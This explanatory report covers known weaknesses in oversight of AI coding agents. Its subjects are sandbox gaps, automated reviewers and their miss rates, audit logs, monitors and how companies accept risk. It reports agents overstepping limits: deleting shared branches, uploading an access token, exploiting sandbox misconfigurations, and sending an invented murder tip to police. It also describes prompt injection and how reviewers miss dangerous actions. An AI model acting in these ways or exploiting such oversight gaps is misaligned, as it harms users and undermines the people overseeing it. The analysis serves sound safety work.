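# How AI agent products ship with known weaknesses in human and automated oversight

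## Oversight of AI agents and what it means to ship a known issue

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions with tools, such as running commands, editing files or browsing websites, over many steps. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents for programming. A user describes a change in ordinary language, and the agent reads the code, edits it and runs the tests. The same abilities let an agent do damage. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an Anthropic engineering article, lists incidents from the company's internal log. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code store. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeagerness, meaning the model took initiative in a way the user did not intend.

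Makers therefore build checks into their products. An oversight mode is any setting or mechanism by which people or automated checks see, approve, block or record what an agent does. No mode in use today is complete, and makers often know this at release. A degraded oversight mode is one that works less well than its users would expect, because it misses actions, does not cover them or does not record them. Outsiders can only partly find out how a company decides which of these weaknesses it can tolerate, where it records that decision and whether it ever revisits it.

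### Where each check acts in a coding task

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to replace an outdated library in a web shop's code, make sure the tests still pass, and send the result to colleagues. The agent reads some files, which most products allow without asking the user, and edits a few of them. Then it runs the tests.

A sandbox restricts which files and networks a command can reach. The operating system enforces the limits while the command runs, so nobody has to approve each command. The usual problem is that a sandbox doesn't cover everything an agent does. According to Anthropic's sandbox documentation, Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands (commands typed to the operating system), while the agent's file tools and various helper programs run outside it. The sandbox is off by default. If a user turns it on but a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands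 without it, unless someone has changed another setting to make the program refuse to start. A user who has turned the sandbox on may therefore have less protection than the setting suggests.

Next the agent needs to download the new library from a site outside the sandbox's limits. In the simplest arrangement, the programmer gets an approval prompt, which is a request to allow the action. This check depends on the programmer's attention, and after many prompts people tend to approve without reading, a problem called approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of prompts, but that rate alone could reflect careless approval, reasonable requests, or both.

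The maker can also have a separate model, instead of the programmer, review the action and allow or block it. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a page of the Codex documentation, describes this as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The sandbox stays the same, and the model reviews only requests to go beyond it. In Anthropic's version, auto mode, the type of action determines whether it is reviewed. Most reads and most edits inside the project go through without review, while most shell commands and web requests go to the reviewing model, which Anthropic calls a classifier.

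The two companies also give their reviewers different evidence. OpenAI's reviewer gets relevant tool outputs along with the conversation. Anthropic withholds tool outputs because they may contain a prompt injection (instructions hidden in content the agent reads, meant to divert it from the user's task). It also withholds the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision. As a result, Anthropic's reviewer sometimes cannot check where the agent got a name or a target, and Anthropic writes that it accepts this limitation.

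An automated reviewer fails mainly by missing dangerous actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, if a programmer wrote "clean up when you're done", the classifier might let the agent delete a colleague's old branch. The reviewer can also lose track of a limit the user has set. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of the Claude Code documentation, explains that the reviewer respects a boundary such as "don't push", but finds it by rereading the conversation each time. The boundary may therefore be lost when the program shortens a long conversation to save space.

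An agent product can keep an audit log, a record of who or what did which action and when. The log format that Anthropic documents for Claude Code has fields for the tool, outcome and source of each permission decision, so an investigator can tell whether a decision came from a programmer's click or a standing rule. But someone must first turn on the log, using the setting described at the start of Anthropic's *Monitoring*. Spencer Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic, notes that Claude Code also removes prompts and tool arguments by default. Without them, an entry may show that the agent used the shell but not what it ran there. According to OpenAI's *Governance*, Codex's compliance exports leave out any use that signs in with an API key (a credential for programs, as opposed to a ChatGPT account), and OpenAI keeps the audit logs for up to 30 days.

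The last check is a monitor that reads transcripts or logs once the work is done. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one example. When security software raises an alert about something Codex did on an employee's machine, an AI triage agent reviews the Codex logs, including the original request and the approval decisions, and sends its analysis to the security team. This review can establish what the agent was trying to do, but it happens too late to stop the action and misses anything the logs didn't record.

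Monitors typically catch problems late, though how late varies a great deal. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a real-time classifier for the company's internal evaluations that blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Separate monitors reviewed transcripts of past evaluations and found sandbox misconfigurations that models had already used. In a more public case in July 2026, an Anthropic model on an internal test sent an invented tip about an unsolved killing to a Philadelphia police website. Police criticised the company for taking two months to report it, according to *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026). A customer who relies on after-the-fact monitoring runs the same kind of risk.

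### A weak check and a check switched off

A user can also turn oversight off. Claude Code has a mode that skips nearly all permission checks, and the first time someone starts an interactive session with it enabled, Anthropic shows a dialog asking them to accept responsibility for what follows. The data company Snowflake offers a similar mode for its agent, and Snowflake's *Permission modes* warns that the agent "can still make destructive changes; you just won't be asked first". This is not a degraded oversight mode in the sense above, because the user does not expect any checks.

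The line is harder to draw in practice, partly because of defaults. On Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, Claude Code sessions in a terminal now normally start in auto mode, so a programmer who has never opened the settings gets an automated reviewer where earlier versions asked a person. Claude Code shows a notice the first time, but it would still be odd to attribute the reviewer's misses to that programmer's choice.

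The other reason is that an old choice can apply more widely than the user intended. People who work with approval prompts often write standing rules that allow whole classes of command, to save clicking. If those rules stayed in force in auto mode, the riskiest commands would never reach the reviewer. Anthropic therefore drops the broadest rules when auto mode starts, but concedes that any list of them "will inevitably be incomplete". Until version 2.1.236, the list omitted the rules for Monitor, a tool that runs commands through the shell, so Claude Code left them in force. The user had written the rule but had good reason to expect auto mode's reviewer to check those commands, so this case belongs with the weak mechanisms.

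### Known issues and accepted risks

A known issue is a defect or limit that the maker knows about when it ships a product, whether or not it plans a fix. The phrase comes from software support, which also uses the related term "known error". Emory University's *Problem Management* defines a known error as a problem that staff have diagnosed and for which they have found a workaround or a permanent solution. Medgar Evers College's help-desk guide, *marking problems as known errors*, adds that when cost or business impact rules out an immediate fix, staff apply the workaround and mark the problem as a known error until a fix is feasible.

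An AI reviewer's misses don't fit this pattern well, because there may be no repair to schedule. Anthropic has partly diagnosed them, but reports that when it tried to correct them by rewording the reviewer's instructions, every change it tried did more harm than good. A better model or more test cases might reduce the misses, but some will remain, and someone has to judge whether they are tolerable.

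That judgement is risk acceptance, a decision by someone with authority to release a product despite a stated remaining risk. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *acceptable risk* as a level of remaining risk within the organisation's defined risk appetite and tolerance, and an *authorizing official* as the senior person who formally assumes responsibility for running a system at that level. A company can know about an issue without anyone having judged its risk acceptable or taken responsibility for it. An engineer can report a gap, and the product can ship the following week without anyone in authority having read the report. From outside, this looks the same as a considered decision to accept the risk.

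### Miss rate and false alarm rate

For a reviewer that allows or blocks, two numbers describe the remaining risk and the cost of reducing it. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of dangerous actions that the check lets through. Recall is one minus this. The false alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless actions that the check blocks. Take an invented reviewer that judges 1,000 actions:

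| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous actions | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless actions | 19 | 931 | 950 |

The miss rate is 10 out of 50, or 20%, so recall is 80%. The false alarm rate is 19 out of 950, or 2%. The reviewer's maker could truthfully advertise that it decides correctly 97% of the time, since 971 of the 1,000 decisions are right. But a reviewer that allowed everything would score 95%, because dangerous actions are rare and overall accuracy mostly reflects the harmless ones.

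Improving one rate tends to worsen the other. If the maker told this reviewer to block whenever in doubt, it might catch 45 of the 50 dangerous actions but stop 95 harmless ones, and the user would again face constant interruptions. Auto mode tries to reduce this tradeoff with two steps. A fast filter leans toward blocking, and a slower step then reasons about whatever the filter flagged. The second step removes most of the false alarms but lets a few more dangerous actions through. In tuning this system, the maker is choosing how much danger to accept in exchange for convenience.

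A miss rate also counts only the actions that reach the reviewer. If another 10 dangerous actions had bypassed review, the reviewer's miss rate would still be 20%, but the product as a whole would have let through 20 out of 60, or 33%.

### Five ways a weakness reaches users

The most informative way to disclose a known weakness is to publish a miss rate. Anthropic reports that auto mode's reviewer missed 17% of a small set of real overeager actions. It argues that this is acceptable because the reviewer is a large improvement on having no checks, though arguably a step back from careful manual approval. Users can at least compare that with their own situation.

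More often, makers state a limit in the documentation without giving a number. OpenAI describes Auto-review as "not a deterministic security guarantee" and adds that it can make mistakes, especially in adversarial or unusual contexts. The page doesn't say how often Auto-review misses something, though it does point to evaluation results published elsewhere.

A preview label gives users even less information. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature as a research preview, a label for products that their makers release but still consider unfinished. Snowflake offers a mode named "Auto (Preview)". Users can't tell from the label alone which part is unfinished, or whether their safety depends on that part.

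Sometimes a user or an outside researcher reports a gap and the company replies that the behaviour is intended. A report about the sandbox that stops working when a component is missing would probably get this answer, since Anthropic documents that behaviour as the default and offers a setting to change it. The company then records no defect and plans no fix, but the user remains as exposed as before.

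Sometimes users receive no notice at all, either because the maker is keeping quiet or because it may not have noticed the problem. The Monitor gap shows how hard it is to tell which afterwards. Anthropic's current documentation describes the gap along with the version that closed it, so the company knew by then, but a reader cannot tell from the note how much earlier it knew.

A product can ship with the same known weakness in several of these ways. Auto mode was released with a preview label and a stated miss rate, and its documentation now includes a general warning that it "does not guarantee safety".

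### Four questions, and why the answers are indirect

Cases as different as a leaky sandbox and a late monitor become comparable if one asks the same things of each:

1. Did the maker know of the weakness at launch?
2. Did it document the weakness where users would see it?
3. What reason did it give for accepting it?
4. What later caused it to review the decision?

Anthropic has explained auto mode's misses unusually fully. Its engineering article describes the mode as new, so Anthropic knew about the misses at or near launch. The article gives the miss rate, and the permission documentation links to the article, but the documentation's own warning does not include the number. Anthropic justifies shipping the mode by comparing it with running no checks. It writes that it will keep enlarging its test set and improving the feature, but it names no date or miss rate that would require it to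 reconsider the decision.

Most cases offer much less, because launch meetings are private, and so are the trackers in which engineers record defects and argue about whether to delay a release. The public sees only what the company later chose to write. Anthropic, for example, has published a handful of adapted entries from its incident log, picked to illustrate what auto mode should block. They don't show how many other entries there are or what anyone decided about them. A dated warning or a fix note can prove that a maker knew of a weakness by a certain day, but it rarely shows who accepted the risk or whether anyone objected.

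Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) is a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. A risk report is a company's published assessment of its models' risks and the safeguards against them. Anthropic redacted parts of the public version, though its own technical staff can read the full report and some outside reviewers were to receive it. Three days after publication, the company amended a passage on its monitoring system. The amendment makes clear that red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to defeat a safeguard, had covered one key component and not the whole system. The changelog records the correction in a single line, without identifying who noticed the problem.

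## Who may accept a known safety weakness, and by what test

Makers of weapons and medical devices also release products with known dangers, and they have had decades to develop procedures for doing so. Someone rates how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. A person with enough authority then accepts the remaining risk, and the organisation records the decision and must revisit it when the facts change.

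### Severity, likelihood and a signature

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), or MIL-STD-882E, sets out such a procedure. Engineers put each hazard in one of four severity categories. The lowest, Negligible, covers losses under $100,000 and injuries that cause no lost workdays. The highest, Catastrophic, includes any death and any loss of $10 million or more. The engineers then choose a probability level, from Frequent down to Improbable, and a matrix combines severity and probability into a risk level of High, Serious, Medium or Low. A hazard that could kill someone but whose probability is Remote rates as Serious.

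The level of a risk determines who may accept it. According to a policy briefing published by NDIA, an American defence-industry association, a programme manager may accept Low and Medium risks, but Serious risks need an executive at the next level up, and High risks need the top acquisition official of the military service or agency. The programme manager, who has a deadline to meet, therefore can't accept the project's worst risks. For Serious and High risks, a representative of the future users, equal in standing to the official who signs, must also agree. All of this must happen before anyone is exposed to the hazard.

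The acceptance goes into a hazard tracking system. According to the briefing, it holds only for a given configuration and operating environment. If accident reports or user feedback change the estimate of the risk, the revised risk needs a new acceptance from the responsible official. Under a rule like this, an AI company would need a new acceptance whenever it changed the model inside an automated reviewer or made that reviewer the default for a new group of customers.

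Two other parts of the standard suit agents fairly well, even though it is a document about weapons. One ranks the ways to reduce a risk, from most to least preferred: removing the hazard through design, changing the design to reduce the hazard, protective devices, warning devices, and finally signs, procedures and training. For the two most severe categories, the standard advises against relying on signs, procedures and training alone. In an agent product, a sandbox is roughly a protective device, and a warning in the documentation is a sign.

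The other part of the standard covers software. According to the standard, engineers can't estimate a software function's failure rate from historical data as they can for hardware, so this part combines severity with the degree of control the software has. In the highest control category, the software acts and nobody has a chance to step in. In a lower category, a person or another system must complete each command. By analogy, an agent moves up this scale when its user turns off approval prompts, even though the model is the same.

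For medical devices, the manufacturer decides whether a risk is acceptable. ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), usually cited as ISO 14971, requires it to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify any levels. The manufacturer must evaluate the remaining risks one by one and then together, disclose them, and keep collecting information once the device is on sale. BSI's *Overall residual risk and the new ISO 14971* explains that the risks are evaluated together because several small ones can combine into an unexpectedly big one. The same might happen with an agent such as Claude Code. Its sandbox doesn't cover the agent's file tools, and auto mode's reviewer doesn't look at most edits inside the project. Each limit may be defensible alone, but a harmful edit inside the project can get past both the sandbox and the reviewer.

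Much like the device manufacturer, an AI company accepts risks on behalf of people who will never see the decision. But a regulator usually checks the manufacturer's work, and a doctor stands between the device and the patient. A programmer who installs a coding agent generally has no such regulator or intermediary.

### Four tests that can disagree

Neither standard defines how much risk is too much. Four tests are in common use, and an invented example shows how much their results can differ. A company sells a coding agent whose automated reviewer misses one dangerous action in ten. Across all customers, agents attempt 500 dangerous actions a month, so 50 get through, at an average cost of $1,000 each. Compared with approval prompts, the reviewer saves customers time worth $400,000 a month.

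One test is whether an imperfect safeguard is **better than the realistic alternative**. Without the reviewer, customers would go back to approving prompts without reading them, or would turn the checks off. If tired users miss three dangerous actions in ten, 150 get through each month, compared with 50 under the reviewer, so the reviewer passes easily. But a bank whose staff read every prompt and miss only one dangerous action in twenty would be worse off with the reviewer. Anthropic uses this kind of comparison to justify auto mode.

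**Below an absolute limit.** Suppose the company decided before testing that no more than 20 dangerous actions a month may get through. The reviewer fails, however bad the alternatives are. A limit like this is hard to argue away in the week before a launch. It also protects people who bear the harm without the benefit, such as a colleague whose work the agent deletes. But someone has to justify the number 20, and a strict limit may drive customers to something worse.

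The **as low as reasonably practicable** test comes from British safety law. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a second reviewer would cost $40,000 a month, catch 20 of the 50 missed actions and prevent losses of $20,000. Paying twice the benefit is arguably not grossly disproportionate, so the product fails the test until the company adds the reviewer. Even then, 30 dangerous actions would still get through, which satisfies this test but exceeds the limit of 20. The test is attractive because it keeps pressure on companies to improve products that are already good enough by other standards. Britain's Health and Safety Executive combines it with an upper limit on risk, above which cost is no excuse in ordinary circumstances. That combination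 would probably suit agents too.

**Benefits exceed risks.** The reviewer costs customers $50,000 a month in losses and saves them $400,000, so it easily passes this test. The test fully counts what people lose when a useful product stays off the market, which is why medicine tolerates some very dangerous treatments. It would also reject the second reviewer, which costs more than it saves. But averages hide rare disasters and who suffers them. If one missed action in a thousand also destroyed a database worth $2 million, average losses would rise to $150,000 a month and the reviewer would still pass, yet some customer would lose a database about every 20 months. Under MIL-STD-882E, a loss of that size is Critical, and at that frequency the risk would probably rate as Serious, which a programme manager has no authority to accept.

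The original reviewer therefore passes two of the tests and fails the other two. A company that doesn't commit to a test in advance can choose one that its product passes.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act contains the rule closest to these older procedures. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider of a high-risk AI system must reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". The remaining risk, both from each hazard and overall, must be "judged to be acceptable". The provider must also test the system before sale against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it set in advance, and must review its risk management regularly. A maximum miss rate would be a natural threshold for an automated reviewer. The article doesn't specify what level of risk is acceptable or who within the company should decide.

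According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes responsibility for this bias as divided asymmetrically between providers and deployers (the organisations that use the system). Awareness seems a weak remedy for approval fatigue, because a programmer can know that they have stopped reading prompts and still approve the next one unread.

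Neither article applies yet, because an amending regulation postponed the high-risk rules. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Under the new dates in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as employment, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have EU safety rules. Even then, an ordinary coding agent would probably fall outside them, because programming is not a listed use. The same agent might be covered if an employer used it to sort job applications. The Act's rules for general-purpose models already apply, but their risk-management duties concern large-scale "systemic" risks from the most capable models. Article 73, on reporting serious incidents, also concerns high-risk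 systems, and the Commission had not published its final guidance on it when the Forum wrote.

California's SB 53, by contrast, has been in force since January 2026. According to Brookings, a Washington research institute, it requires developers to review their safety frameworks every year and to publish a transparency report before releasing a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat. The law firm Goodwin (2025) adds that developers may include the transparency report in a system card. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, developers must also send the state, every three months, an assessment of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The California Legislature exempted these assessments and the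 incident reports from its public records law, so a company can tell the state in these documents that it has accepted a risk, and the public cannot request them.

An ordinary product defect falls far below SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk. To meet it, a model must be capable of materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The law does address oversight directly in one type of reportable incident. A developer must report when a model deceives it, outside a test, to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if the episode shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. An incident in which a reviewer lets an overeager agent delete a customer's files would not qualify.

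The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes how New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier models, but these laws are mostly about disclosure. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, finds that California sets no substantive standard for releasing a frontier model and that audits are optional. This may change, as on 18 November the Governor of California announced next steps towards mandatory standards (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), though these are not yet law.

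NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, covers harms of any size, which includes ordinary defects such as a sandbox that silently fails to start. It calls on organisations to document unmitigated risks to the businesses that acquire an AI system and to its end users. But the framework is voluntary, and it lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. General consumer and liability law also applies to a defective agent, mostly after someone has suffered harm.

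### What the companies' own frameworks cover

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was practice for a future obligation under the company's policy at the time. Once its models became capable enough, Anthropic would have to explain how it had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals "to acceptable levels". Bowman and colleagues chose the title "risk report" because they were describing the existing level of risk without claiming that it met any predetermined level. They judged the risk of catastrophic sabotage by the models to be very low but not completely negligible. An internal review team and METR, an independent evaluator, both endorsed that assessment, though they doubted some of the argument and evidence.

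Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) adds a justification for continuing despite known risks. It covers four catastrophic risks: sabotage by AI models, automated research, and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons threat. It distinguishes marginal risk, the risk Anthropic's systems add to that from other developers, from absolute risk, the risk that would exist if every developer had similar models and practices. The distinction is useful because a company that considers only marginal risk can always excuse its own risk by pointing to a careless competitor.

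Anthropic then concludes that its development and deployment "pass a societal cost-benefit test", because they keep it in a position to do beneficial work. The final test is therefore whether benefits exceed risks, and the determination names no level of risk that benefits couldn't outweigh. Anthropic describes the benefits at some length but doesn't estimate their size. It concedes, as a caveat, that its effect on the pace of AI development is difficult to analyse. It expects the argument from benefits to matter more if risks rise, which is also when the lack of a stated limit would matter most.

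The report describes how Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of Claude Code, but as a protection against sabotage. It contains no decision on whether a particular miss rate is tolerable for customers. Anthropic says that its usage policy and other research address concerns beyond these catastrophic risks, and that it handles SB 53's requirements in separate compliance documents.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework comes closer to the military model because it identifies who accepts the risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements, under certain conditions, if a competitor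 releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Someone at OpenAI presumably accepted the limits of Auto-review in Codex, but the framework did not require that decision to go to the chief executive.

### Normalization of deviance

Formal acceptance can also go wrong when everyone follows the procedure, as the sociologist Diane Vaughan showed in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because rubber seals called O-rings failed in a booster rocket joint on an unusually cold morning.

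The booster's seals were not designed to withstand erosion by hot gas, but engineers found erosion after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They calculated that a seal could survive more damage than they had seen, noted that there was a backup seal, and classed the risk as acceptable. When they found more damage after later flights, they repeated the analysis and widened the range of damage they considered normal. On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, argued against flying in the cold. They couldn't prove their case to NASA's usual standard, and their own managers overruled them.

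Vaughan found that people mostly followed the rules, and recorded and approved each new acceptance of the risk at formal reviews, although many outsiders had assumed that managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance, in which a departure from what the design allowed gradually became an expected part of flying for those working with it. The episode is a reason not to put too much faith in signed approvals, since NASA had many of them.

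With AI agents, the clearest evidence of normalization would be a company relaxing a limit because nothing bad has happened yet. For example, a company might require human approval before its agent changes a customer's database, then make approval optional after six months because there were no incidents. There would be evidence against normalization if the company had instead tested its automated reviewer on a large set of realistic dangerous changes and found that the reviewer missed fewer than careful users did.

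A record without serious incidents is some evidence of safety, but usually less than it seems. If 1,000 independent sessions pass without one, the company can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.3%, because at that rate 1,000 sessions would all pass safely about 5% of the time (0.997 to the power of 1,000). In a product with a million sessions a month, that would still allow up to about 3,000 serious incidents a month. The calculation also holds only if someone would have noticed every incident, which is doubtful where logs are off by default.

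New measurements don't automatically clear a company either. The shuttle engineers had measured a seal that eroded by a third of its radius on one flight. Because tests suggested that the seal would fail only if it eroded by its full radius, officials described this as a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, objected that the design called for no erosion at all, so the erosion was evidence of a problem and couldn't be used to measure safety. A measurement is convincing if it tests the actual danger under the conditions users will face, and if a bad result would have made the company keep the limit.

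The distinction matters for auto mode, which has gone from a research preview to the default mode on several plans. If Anthropic made that change mainly because the preview had passed without serious incidents, the decision would fit Vaughan's pattern. A miss rate below the original 17%, measured on the reviewer that customers now use, would be good evidence against that explanation.

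## What companies report at launch about reviewers that miss dangerous actions

OpenAI's first web-browsing agents, Operator (January 2025) and ChatGPT agent (July 2025), asked the user to confirm consequential actions, such as a purchase, while a separate monitor looked for prompt injections. OpenAI described this design in each agent's system card, a document that a company publishes with a model or product to report its tests, risks and safeguards. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave their coding agent an automated reviewer that takes over most approval decisions from the user. Both companies published test results around the time of release, including estimates of how many dangerous actions the reviewer misses.

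### How auto mode decides what to block

Anthropic released auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026. It sorts actions into three tiers: tools that can't change anything (such as those for reading and searching files), edits inside the project folder, and everything else. The first two tiers run without review, as does anything the user's own narrow rules allow. Anthropic reasons that reviewing project edits would slow down routine coding, and that programmers can check them through version control, which stores earlier versions of the code. That works for code already saved there, but an agent that overwrites unsaved work may destroy the only copy.

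This group includes shell commands, web requests, edits outside the project, and the launch of subagents, which are agents that take on part of the work. The reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch. In a fast first stage, it answers only yes or no to whether it should block the action. Most actions clear this stage. The few that look suspicious go to a slower second stage, where the reviewer reasons through the same material again.

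The reviewer's default instructions contain more than twenty rules about what to block, such as destroying data, sending it to outsiders, weakening security or skipping checks on shared systems. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user approves it. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the reviewer should block the deletion, because the job may belong to someone else. By default, the reviewer trusts only the code repository the user is working in, though a company can add its own services.

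Anthropic also tested changes to what the reviewer reads. When the reviewer could also read the agent's prose and the tool outputs, which the released version withholds, it did worse on overeager actions. When it read only the tool calls, without the user's messages, it missed fewer dangerous actions than any other version but also blocked actions the user had clearly asked for. Anthropic did not release that version, presumably because users wouldn't have tolerated the false alarms.

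Since the reviewer never reads tool outputs, Anthropic added a separate probe that scans them for prompt injections before the agent sees them. The agent still receives suspicious content, but with a warning attached. The engineering article gives no detection rate for this probe. The reviewer also checks subagent tasks at both ends. It can refuse a task when the main agent hands it over, but can only add a warning when the results come back.

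When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way and not try to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops and asks the user, or ends the process if it is running unattended. This fallback helps when an agent keeps trying to do something dangerous, but not when the reviewer approves a dangerous action on the first attempt, because then there are no blocks to count.

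### What the 17% figure measures

Anthropic tested the reviewer on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, which it used to measure false alarms. The second was 52 real overeager actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The third was 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
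| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also roughly triples the miss rate on both sets of dangerous actions. Anthropic describes this as "a few more" dangerous actions getting through, which understates the increase.

The article calls 17% "the honest number", and it deserves credit for printing it next to the more flattering 5.7%. But 17% of 52 is only about nine cases, and the 95% confidence interval (using Wilson's method, which suits small samples) runs from roughly 9% to 30%. So the true miss rate on actions like these could plausibly be half the published figure or nearly double it. The same calculation for the synthetic leaks gives a much narrower range, about 4% to 7%, but Anthropic generated those leaks for the test.

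The interval accounts only for random variation in a sample of 52 cases, and there are other reasons to doubt the estimate. The set includes only dangerous actions that somebody noticed, and the ones everyone missed may well be harder for a reviewer to catch too. The cases also come from Anthropic's staff, who probably give their agents different work from most customers. Anthropic used the same set to tune the first stage and to compare versions of what the reviewer reads, and a system usually performs somewhat better on the cases it was tuned on than on new ones. Most of these problems suggest that the real miss rate is above 17%, but the published data aren't enough to estimate by how much.

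### An example with 20 dangerous actions

Miss rates are hard to picture without knowing how common dangerous actions are, and Anthropic's article doesn't give that number. In a hypothetical example, a company's agents might send the reviewer 10,000 actions, 20 of them dangerous.

With a miss rate of 17%, the reviewer lets through about 3 of the 20 dangerous actions and stops the other 17 or so. With a false alarm rate of 0.4%, it also blocks about 40 of the 9,980 harmless actions, so around 70% of its blocks are mistakes. Most of these mistakes wouldn't reach the user, because the agent usually finds another way to do the job.

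Across the 9% to 30% interval, the number of dangerous actions that go ahead would range from about 2 to about 6.

If Anthropic had used only the first stage, the reviewer would probably have let through just 1 dangerous action, but it would have blocked almost 850 harmless ones. The second stage prevents about 800 of those false alarms and lets through about two more dangerous actions. Most teams would accept that tradeoff if the two actions deleted old branches that a colleague could restore, but a team whose agents can reach its production database might not.

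The results also depend on the assumed share of dangerous actions. If only 2 actions in 10,000 were dangerous, the reviewer would miss one about every 30,000 actions, and nearly all its blocks would be false alarms. A team could then go weeks without a serious miss and conclude that the reviewer catches everything.

### Anthropic's reason for accepting the misses

Anthropic defends the 17% miss rate by comparing auto mode with skipping all permission checks. In the example, all 20 dangerous actions would go ahead without a reviewer, and about 3 do with one. Anthropic says the mode is for people who skip the checks, and for tasks where careful approval takes more effort than the extra safety is worth. It concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backward for careful users, and warns that it is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes ...".

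This seems a reasonable argument for offering auto mode as an option, but the article doesn't measure how many dangerous actions careful users miss, so readers can't tell how much less safe auto mode would be for them. The argument also relies on auto mode being chosen by people who would otherwise skip the checks. Auto mode is now the default on several plans, so it also reaches programmers who never skipped them, and the launch article doesn't justify the mode for that group.

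### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI released its own reviewer, Auto-review, in April 2026. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) justify it mainly by how users respond to annoying approval prompts. Some switch to Full Access mode, where the sandbox no longer restrains the agent, and others approve commands they don't understand. A sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had written rules that allowed every command beginning with "python", and such commands can do almost anything a program can.

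Codex depends on its sandbox more than Claude Code does. The agent works freely inside the sandbox and needs permission only to go beyond it, for example to reach the network or edit files elsewhere. A separate Codex agent, running on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting, reviews each request by considering the user's intent, the context, the security policy and the likely effect. OpenAI says this reviewer can also look things up without changing anything, but rarely does.

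After the reviewer denies an action, the agent must find a materially safer way to proceed or ask the user. Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten within its last 50 reviews in the same turn. The user can approve one retry of the exact action. The reviewer then reviews the retry, treating the user's approval as evidence, and can still refuse if the policy forbids overriding that kind of denial.

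Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the results with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from internal use. The agent carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox and asked to leave it for the other 720, each of which would have interrupted someone under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of these requests and denied 7. After 4 of the denials the agent found a safer approach, and after the other 3 it stopped and asked the user.

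That is a large gain in convenience, but the snapshot can't establish safety. It doesn't show how many of the 713 approved requests were dangerous or how many of the 7 denied requests were harmless, so readers can't calculate a miss rate or a false alarm rate from it. OpenAI also reports that Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved themselves. But OpenAI introduced the feature partly because users approve things they shouldn't, and a dangerous command that both the user and Auto-review approve counts as a success in this measure.

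For safety, OpenAI used existing and synthetic test cases, because its real traffic contains too few dangerous actions. It reports three recall figures:

- Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. Its miss rate was therefore 9.7%.
- It caught 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. That is a miss rate of 0.7%.
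- On the hard version of MonitoringBench, a set of test transcripts, it caught 96.1%, for a miss rate of 3.9%. Here OpenAI counted a success if the reviewer would have rejected any action in the whole transcript.

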